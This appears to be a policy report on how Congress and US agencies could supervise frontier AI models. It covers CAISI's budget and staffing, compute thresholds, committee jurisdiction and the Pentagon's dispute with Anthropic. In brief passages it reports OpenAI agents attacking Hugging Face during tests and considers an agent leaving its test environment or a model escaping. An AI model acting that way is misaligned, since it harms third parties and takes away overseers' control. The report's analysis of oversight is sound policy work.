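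The sponsors had planned for this problem a few weeks earlier. In June Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have put CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI could also have hired "critical technical experts" at salaries above the usual government limits. The draft would have made CAISI responsible for licensing auditors as well. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept the duties without the funding.

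Later proposals haven't clearly fixed this. Trahan's November outline would add to the office's work, but without the full text we can't yet tell whether she plans to pay for the extra staff.

Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, authorises $20 million a year through 2032, while his bill to create a regulator provides no funds. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. But the center couldn't serve as the Under Secretary's regulatory office, because H.R. 9363 prohibits it from exercising "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

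An authorisation only permits spending, and the money comes from a separate appropriation, which is often smaller. For fiscal 2027 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI and told NIST to use part of it for a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. The committee also wants NIST to write a new security framework for the AI that federal agencies use, and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days. CAISI could therefore get $5 million more than this year's appropriation and still have less time for testing.

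### How many reviewers?

Developers announced nine notable models in September 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon; Meta's Muse Spark 1.3; and xAI's Grok 4.7. If a law covered all nine and developers kept up this rate, reviewers would have about nine models under review at any time with 30-day reviews, or about eighteen with 60-day reviews.

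A review as broad as the one in the American AI Security Act might need a team of ten: two specialists each in hacking, biology, chemistry and radiological weapons, an engineer to run the model, and someone to lead the team and write the report. To review 108 models a year, the agency would need 90 reviewers if each review took 30 days and 180 if it took 60. At $350,000 a year per reviewer, including benefits and office space, staff would cost about $32 million or $63 million a year, before any spending on computing power. CAISI's $15 million would come to about $139,000 per model, less than half the annual cost of one reviewer.

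CAISI has worked much more slowly than this. It signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month.

The rules on coverage change the result a great deal:

| Models covered | Reviews started each month | Staff for 30-day reviews | Staff for 60-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
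| All nine | 9 | 90 | 180 |
| Each developer's most capable new model | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Only those with a new whole number in their name | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The last rule would cover only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It would be a poor rule, since a developer could avoid review by calling its next model 6.2. Covering each developer's most capable model seems more sensible, because a weaker model from the same company usually adds little danger, though it could add some if its safeguards were worse.

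A compute threshold would probably fall between the first two rows. Smaller models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash may have needed less than 10^26 operations, although developers rarely publish the figure. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold but not lower it. An overworked office might raise the threshold to reduce its workload. The bill ties the threshold to catastrophic risk to prevent this, but the Under Secretary would decide what level that required. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

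September may also have been an unusually busy month. But the nine are all American, and a law that covered substantially modified versions could require several reviews of one model. An agency staffed for an average month would fall behind in a busy one, and under the American AI Security Act a developer could then release its model unreviewed.

### Pay, clearances and computing power

Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says even average AI specialists earn far more in industry. At the top of the market, OpenAI's stock-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, six times the federal maximum, The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025.

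Congress has tried to address this with exceptions. H.R. 9363 would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive rates, according to PolicyRisk. That is enough for one and a half of the ten-person teams in the example. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew that one too.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants specialists to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced a similar program, the US Tech Force, which planned to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000, mostly to build software and AI systems for agencies. Two years is long enough to be useful, but a specialist who needs a security clearance might spend a third of that time waiting, since a first top-secret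 clearance took about eight months on average in late 2024. Someone who applied on 1 February 2027 would get it around the start of October, two months after the FRONTIER Act's rules were due.

Clearances also generally require American citizenship, which excludes many of the best candidates. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 only 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had studied as undergraduates in the United States, slightly fewer than had in China. Some of the others will have since become citizens, so the figure exaggerates the problem. An agency could also leave much of the testing unclassified and use its cleared staff only for tests involving weapons or the most serious hacking.

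Hiring people from industry for short tours keeps the agency's knowledge current, but a reviewer who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit from OpenAI would normally have to sell any shares in the company or avoid working on its models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

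Congress could also impose the one-year post-employment ban that applies to senior bank examiners. At OpenAI's average stock compensation, waiting a year could cost a reviewer the equivalent of six years of top federal pay. A ban limited to companies the person had reviewed would cost reviewers less, but with only five large developers, it would soon cover most of the market. Excluding everyone who has worked in industry would be worse, because the next good candidate may well have a history like that of Burns, who lost his job over his previous employer.

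Reviewers also need a lot of computing power. In 2025 a group led by Princeton researchers ran AI agents through 21,730 tests on fairly short tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. If a serious attempt to break into a copy of a hospital network cost $100 and reviewers made 10,000 attempts, testing one model would cost $1 million. Testing nine models a month would cost $108 million a year, more than the entire budget in the Great American AI Act.

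The developer could provide the computing power for tests, as companies do for METR. This is cheaper for taxpayers, but the developer may see the tests unless the law forbids it. Running the model on government machines avoids that problem, but then the agency needs advanced chips and must guard the weights. The Energy Department already has large supercomputers, and Britain has promised its AI institute priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

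### How Britain recruited its testers

The UK institute is perhaps the best evidence that a government can hire these people. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that its interim director was previously the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

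It did this without matching private pay. In 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), more than half of it as an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. That total is below the American federal maximum, so pay alone can't explain why CAISI is so much smaller.

CAISI's budget is a more obvious explanation. At $350,000 a person, its $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and no computing power, and FedScoop reports that Congress has given the center the same amount three years in a row. The British institute can also offer researchers a stable employer, a lot of computing power and the chance to publish. CAISI can offer little of this while its directors keep leaving and its reports stay unpublished. Still, Britain is only one case, and an American agency would probably have to pay somewhat more to hire the same people, because salaries outside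 the big AI companies are lower in London than in San Francisco.

### A new agency or an existing one?

An existing agency can usually start sooner than a new one. CAISI already has agreements with developers, working tests and staff who can run them. A new agency would need a head, offices, a payroll and secure computers before it could review anything. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, took a year to open.

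A new agency can start quickly if it takes over existing staff. President Nixon proposed the Environmental Protection Agency in July 1970, and it opened that December with more than 5,000 employees from other parts of the government. An AI agency would have few existing staff to take over, and moving CAISI's staff into a new department would not make a 30-day review any easier.

Expertise is also spread across the government. The NSA has experts in hacking, the Energy Department's laboratories in nuclear weapons, and CAISI in testing language models. CAISI already runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who advise on its evaluations and sometimes take part in them. A single new agency would have to hire its own specialists in all these fields or borrow them, so it would need something like the taskforce anyway.

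The NSA is the strongest candidate for keeping secrets, since it already protects some of the government's most sensitive information. But its secrecy would make it bad at warning the public. A classified report would be little help to a hospital that wants to know whether a model can break into its network.

A bigger problem is that the NSA both protects computers and breaks into them. For more than five years, it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying instead of telling the company about it. Someone stole EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and published it in April 2017. The following month, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An NSA reviewer with early access to a model that finds such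 flaws would have to choose each time between reporting the flaw and keeping it for spying, and the agency would hold material that is well worth stealing.

Commerce has its own conflict of interest, because its main job is to help American business grow. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) only allows the Secretary of Commerce to study a transfer or the creation of a separate agency within the department.

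The best first step is probably to expand CAISI within the Commerce Department, raise its budget to closer to $100 million, and remove the cap of 15 on its best-paid experts. The NSA and the Energy Department could lend staff for classified tests without running the reviews. A different office should have the power to approve or stop a model. Developers could then still speak fairly openly to the testers, and the officials making the decision would not have helped the company fix its model. Congress could later move both offices out of Commerce, once they had enough staff to justify a separate agency.

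## What do legislators need to supervise AI?

Congress would have to create and fund any agency that reviews or stops models, and later notice if that agency does its job badly. Legislators need some technical knowledge for this, but many of the decisions are political ones that experts can't make for them.

### Statutes, budgets, confirmations, hearings and subpoenas

Writing a statute takes the most technical knowledge, because a slightly wrong definition can exempt the very thing legislators were worried about, as the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing may do. But the main choice behind a definition is political. An engineer may be able to estimate how often a model would help someone build a weapon, but can't say how much of that risk the public should accept.

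Legislators also need skill in drafting. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has 22 numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model, so a judge would almost certainly conclude that Congress meant paragraph 12.

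Budgets depend mostly on political priorities, though someone has to know what testing a model costs. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. She complains that agencies have withheld money that Congress told them to spend. A law that reserved a fixed sum for testing frontier models would make it harder, though not impossible, for agencies to withhold that money.

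Confirming senior officials also takes mainly political judgement, although senators have to be able to tell an expert from a confident amateur. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would not vote on the Under Secretary for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The essay suggests that the omission is left over from an earlier draft, which gave most of the same duties to CAISI's director.

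At a public hearing in October, Australian legislators got OpenAI and Anthropic to acknowledge that it was up to the companies whether to report breaches. In the US Congress, each member usually has about five minutes to ask questions, so a witness who knows the subject better can often give a narrow answer and wait for the next questioner. This is much harder to do when the member has a well-briefed assistant.

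According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the chair of the House Oversight Committee currently need only consult the committee's senior member from the other party before issuing a subpoena. The decision to issue one is political, but a useful subpoena needs technical detail. A demand for "all documents about AI safety" might produce a million pages, whereas one for monitoring alerts and staff messages about agents' internet access between 1 May and 16 July 2026 would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the earlier probing of its site.

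If a company defies a House subpoena, the House can vote to hold it in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, so the president's appointees could protect a company he favours. The House can also sue, but that can take years.

### Where Congress gets technical advice

Congress used to have its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study new technologies at the request of its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 studies, which typically took a year or more and set out policy options without choosing between them. In 1983, for example, the OTA found little evidence that lie detectors were reliable for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for this purpose.

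Republicans closed the OTA in 1995, after winning both houses of Congress. They wanted to cut government spending, starting with Congress itself, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also suspected it of favouring Democrats, partly because it had doubted that President Reagan's missile defence system would work.

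Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left the money out.

Two other bodies now do parts of the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a science and technology team, set up in 2019, that assesses technologies and audits federal science programmes. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions in confidence and writes neutral briefings on every subject Congress deals with.

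| Body | Approximate staff | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | 140 when it closed | Long studies with policy options |
| GAO's science and technology team | More than 100 | Technology assessments and audits |
| Congressional Research Service | 600, on all subjects | Briefings and confidential answers |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 20 | Briefings of a few pages |

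The GAO team is therefore not much smaller than the OTA was. But it can't inspect a developer on its own authority, because the GAO's right to demand records mainly covers federal agencies and their contractors. It is also vulnerable to whichever party holds the majority in Congress. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the whole GAO's budget by almost half, though the final law kept it level.

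The British office, known as POST, has served both houses of Parliament since 1989. It keeps costs down by bringing in doctoral students to write briefings for three months at a time. An office of this size can tell a legislator what training compute is, but it could not check whether a regulator had tested a model properly. POST has outlived several changes of government, which suggests a small, cheap office is at least easier to keep open.

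### After the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. These majorities give them the committee chairs, but the chairs' subpoena powers depend on rules that the House has yet to adopt (The Rio Times, *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the many technology investigations that lawmakers have already promised.

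Passing a law will be harder than opening an investigation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do better to align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. But the framework goals listed in the AP's article, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, don't include stopping a dangerous model.

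Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Some want a select committee, which one chamber sets up for a particular subject, and others want a joint committee with members from both chambers. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, Senator John Hickenlooper made the same proposal to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader while withholding his endorsement.

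One of them, Chris Van Hollen, promised a joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). But Chuck Schumer won the vote on 1 December and hasn't stated his position.

Schumer tried something similar in 2023, when he formed a bipartisan working group on AI. It recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Hickenlooper complains of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, thinks that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' nominee for Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee as of October. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

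### Too many committees

AI affects the work of most committees, so bills on the same danger go to different ones. Four such bills involve five committees. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers is in the Education and Workforce Committee.

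Each committee can normally amend only the parts of a bill within its own jurisdiction. The Speaker can set deadlines for the secondary committees, but a chair who dislikes a bill can still delay it by not scheduling a markup, the meeting where members amend and vote on it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the whistleblower bill has been pending without a markup since May 2025. Even when every committee acts, someone has to reconcile their versions, and the Senate has its own committees.

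Investigations have the same problem. Three House committees planned a joint hearing to question Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how advanced chips may have reached China. The Republican majority then dropped the Intelligence Committee from the hearing and said the committee would hold its own classified session. But the office of the committee's senior Democrat said the chairman had not yet formally requested one (International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026)).

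The closest precedent for a single AI committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. It could send bills directly to both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members and staff came to know the subject well, but they also became keen promoters of nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of an AI committee could likewise become promoters of AI, so rotating them and letting other committees keep their investigative powers would be sensible. The committee would also need the power to send bills to the floor, since without it the committee would mostly just add more hearings for executives.

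### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members who share an interest in the subject. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. Smalley counts seven Republicans among the 26, and Moran is also a Republican.

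The older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, which Beyer also co-chairs, mainly informs members about the technology. The new caucus also plans to respond to serious incidents by having developers, technical experts and officials brief members and staff and suggest what Congress could do.

Briefings could be useful because Congress sometimes legislates before it knows what happened. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and more than a month before METR reported on the attack. A good briefing might have warned them that the bill's exemption for tests could exclude the attack.

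But the caucus has no subpoena power, so a developer could decline to come or send someone who knows little. Its members may also struggle to agree on a response, because they include the sponsors of several competing bills, among them Casar, Gottheimer, Lieu and the two members who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

### Which models should a law cover?

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, discovers a better method and uses it to train Heron 2 from scratch with only 6 × 10^25 operations. Heron 2 is better at everything, including hacking. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, Heron cost about $417 million to train and Heron 2 about $83 million.

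| Law or proposal | Test for coverage | Would it cover Heron 2? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 operations | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | More than 10^25 operations | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; revenue and AI spending determine the duties | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; revenue determines the duties | No |
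| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue from the system | No |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Hacking ability | Yes, if it is good enough at hacking |

Every American test based on 10^26 operations or on computing cost would miss the more dangerous of the two models. This has probably happened already. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model.

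The FRONTIER Act would cover some successor models. If the developer made Heron 2 by training Heron further, the bill would count the compute used for both, and the total of 3.6 × 10^26 would be well over the threshold. If the developer trained Heron 2 from scratch, Heron's compute would not count towards the total. The company would still be a frontier developer because of Heron, but its safety framework would not have to cover Heron 2, and Commerce could not normally issue an emergency order against the new model.

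The bill's financial tests also have a gap. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, says tying coverage to research spending spares smaller companies (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that a spending test catches companies with modest revenue and very high costs. But the heavier duties apply only if a company also earned more than $50 million over three years. A start-up that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

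Better methods will widen the main gap. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, when the Under Secretary's first review of the threshold would be due. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider such efficiency gains but can only raise the threshold, not lower it. This restriction protects small companies from an overzealous official, but it also rules out the most obvious response to models like Heron 2.

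Lowering the fixed threshold to 10^25 would catch Heron 2, but it would also catch many models that are no longer especially capable, and better methods would eventually allow capable models to stay below it too. Lawmakers' real concern is capability, but officials can measure that only after at least some training, and only if they have good tests.

*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) describes a proposal to monitor one capability directly, how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves. A sensible general law would probably use compute to decide who must notify the government before training, and capability tests to decide which models need stricter supervision.

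### How much should Congress leave to an agency?

Companies know what a detailed statute requires of them, and a hostile administration can't rewrite it. But Congress would have to pass another law whenever the technology changed. With delegation, Congress sets the aim and an agency fills in the details, which is faster but gives the politicians who control the agency more influence.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the responsible Secretary to set "capability or other thresholds", after consulting experts, for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The thresholds could cover Heron 2 without a new law, but a Secretary who opposed regulation could set them so high that no model met them. Under a failed bill from 2024, Commerce would only have recommended changes to a 10^26 definition every two years,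 based on what models could do, and Congress would have decided whether to adopt them (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). That keeps elected legislators responsible, but they might ignore the recommendations.

The EU combines the two approaches. The AI Act sets a numerical threshold, but the European Commission can raise or lower it and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. Congress could copy this and require the agency to publish its reasons for each change.

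American courts would still decide how far an agency's power reached. From 1984, under the *Chevron* decision, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although an agency's expertise may help to persuade them. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a future AI law. She said Congress would knowingly leave gaps in it, and doubted that Congress would want judges to fill them.

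The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "loss of control", a term the bill's definitions don't explain. If an agent left its test environment but kept working on its assigned task, Commerce might call that a loss of control, while the developer might reply that it could have switched the agent off at any moment. Before 2024 a judge might well have deferred to Commerce, but now the judge would have to decide which reading is better.

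The result would be different for "substantial modification", the kind of change to a model that triggers new duties, because the bill expressly tells the Under Secretary to write the criteria. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate in this way. A judge would mainly check that the criteria stayed within the bill's limits and that the Under Secretary had given sensible reasons for them. Judges also still tend to accept an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

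Congress can therefore keep much of the old flexibility by stating which terms an agency may define. Rep. Trahan's office describes the rule-making power in the FRONTIER Act as "narrow", so legislators would need to add "loss of control" to the list of terms the agency may define.

### Are politicians too ignorant to regulate AI?

In April 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users didn't pay. Zuckerberg's answer, "Senator, we run ads", became a standard joke about Congress and technology. Some people conclude that politicians should leave AI to those who understand it.

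Few members of Congress could design a clinical trial or a wing, but they don't need to in order to regulate medicines and aircraft. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. Legislators decided who should bear the burden of proof, and specialists at the Food and Drug Administration judge whether a particular trial meets it.

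AI bills involve similar choices, such as whether a developer may release its model if officials miss their deadline. A legislator can decide that without knowing how a model works.

The objection is stronger when legislators have to judge the experts. Congress learned of the aviation regulator's failings over the Boeing 737 MAX only after the two crashes, when House investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records. AI is harder to oversee than aviation because specialists disagree more about which tests matter and many of the best-informed specialists work for the developers.

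Legislators can ask a supervising agency how many reviews it finished on time, how often developers rejected its recommendations, and whether a second team got the same result when it repeated a test. Members of Congress can understand the answers, but they need someone independent of the agency to check them. The GAO's technology team seems the best candidate, since it already exists and has about the right number of staff. Congress would have to give it a legal right to access the models and enough money to repeat a sample of the agency's tests.

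## What are the risks of putting politicians in charge?

An agency with good testers, overseen by attentive legislators, can still take orders from a president with other priorities. American politicians used their power over AI companies in two disputes in 2026. In one, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused a contract term. In the other, officials investigated a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected smuggling, and the president later pressed Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive.

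### The argument for elected control

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The public bears most of the risk from frontier AI.
2. The companies that build it have interests that conflict with the public's.
3. Voters can remove politicians who decide badly, but they can't remove a company's executives.
4. Politicians should therefore have the final say over dangerous models.

It is hard to dispute that AI companies expose others to risks they didn't agree to. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia, for example, agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. This gives the public a strong claim to set the rules for AI, but that is different from having a minister decide each case. People also bear the risk of a wrongful conviction, and most democracies still keep politicians out of individual trials.

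Politicians may have conflicts of interest, such as investments, donors and an election to win. The companies have conflicts of interest too, which is a good reason for someone else to check them. After senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted", according to the Associated Press.

Most of the argument therefore rests on voters' power to remove politicians. Voters do seem to care about AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. However, each voter has only one vote to cover AI, taxes, wars and everything else. The Constitution bars President Trump from a third term, so voters can't remove him at the next election. They also can't punish a decision they never hear about, and the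 NSA would probably keep much of its reviewing secret.

Elected control makes the most sense for questions that have no technical answer, such as whether an army should let an AI model choose its targets. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital military supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product. An elected government has a better claim to decide on those uses than a company's founders.

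### The argument against

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also use that power to help a friend or hurt a critic. Under the American AI Security Act, for instance, the NSA could clear a donor's model in 30 days, spend 60 days reviewing a rival's, and give a plausible technical reason for both decisions.

Politicians also work to a short timetable. A president might hurry through a release that lifts the stock market, or hold back an embarrassing report until after an election, while the harm from a bad decision may appear only years later.

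A less obvious danger is that the government wants to use the technology itself. A safety supervisor normally asks for more restrictions on a model, but an army or a police force may want fewer. If the same government can delay the company's next release, the company will find it difficult to refuse a request to loosen them.

Supporters of elected control can rightly reply that executives also favour friends and chase short-term gains, usually without having to explain themselves to a judge. But a customer who dislikes one company can often switch to another, while a company that falls out with the federal government has no other federal government to turn to.

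### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

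On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He also said he might get Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods.

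Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

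The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the laws differ.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
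| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Lack of notice before the designation | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the Pentagon was running it. Its remaining reason was that it couldn't trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's criticism in the press. Yet the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was still discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos.

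According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a future Claude might refuse a lawful military task, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The judges held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

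The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because both courts also ruled on the government's motive and reached opposite conclusions from largely the same record. Party politics doesn't fully explain the split among the Washington judges either. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, nominated the dissenter, Karen Henderson (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

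On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, but Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

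Whatever the courts finally decide, the Pentagon didn't need these penalties to keep control of the military, because it could choose another supplier and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Hegseth's threats were also inconsistent. He proposed to treat the same company as either essential to national security or a danger to it, depending on its answer, which looks more like bargaining than a finding about risk. The majority's best argument, that a customer may reasonably want a clean break from a supplier that keeps changing its product, doesn't explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

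The dispute could also make safety supervision harder. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael also held it against Anthropic that an executive had asked how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Michael now handles incident reporting for the president's Super Intelligence Force, and his treatment of Anthropic may make developers less willing to tell him about an escaped model.

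### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. It has bought more than $4 billion worth of chips and equipment from Nvidia since 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. American officials suspect it helped Chinese customers get around limits on exports of advanced chips.

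The story became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, admitted on 8 November that they had had an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring him back, but it had done so by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, as Lau and colleagues report.

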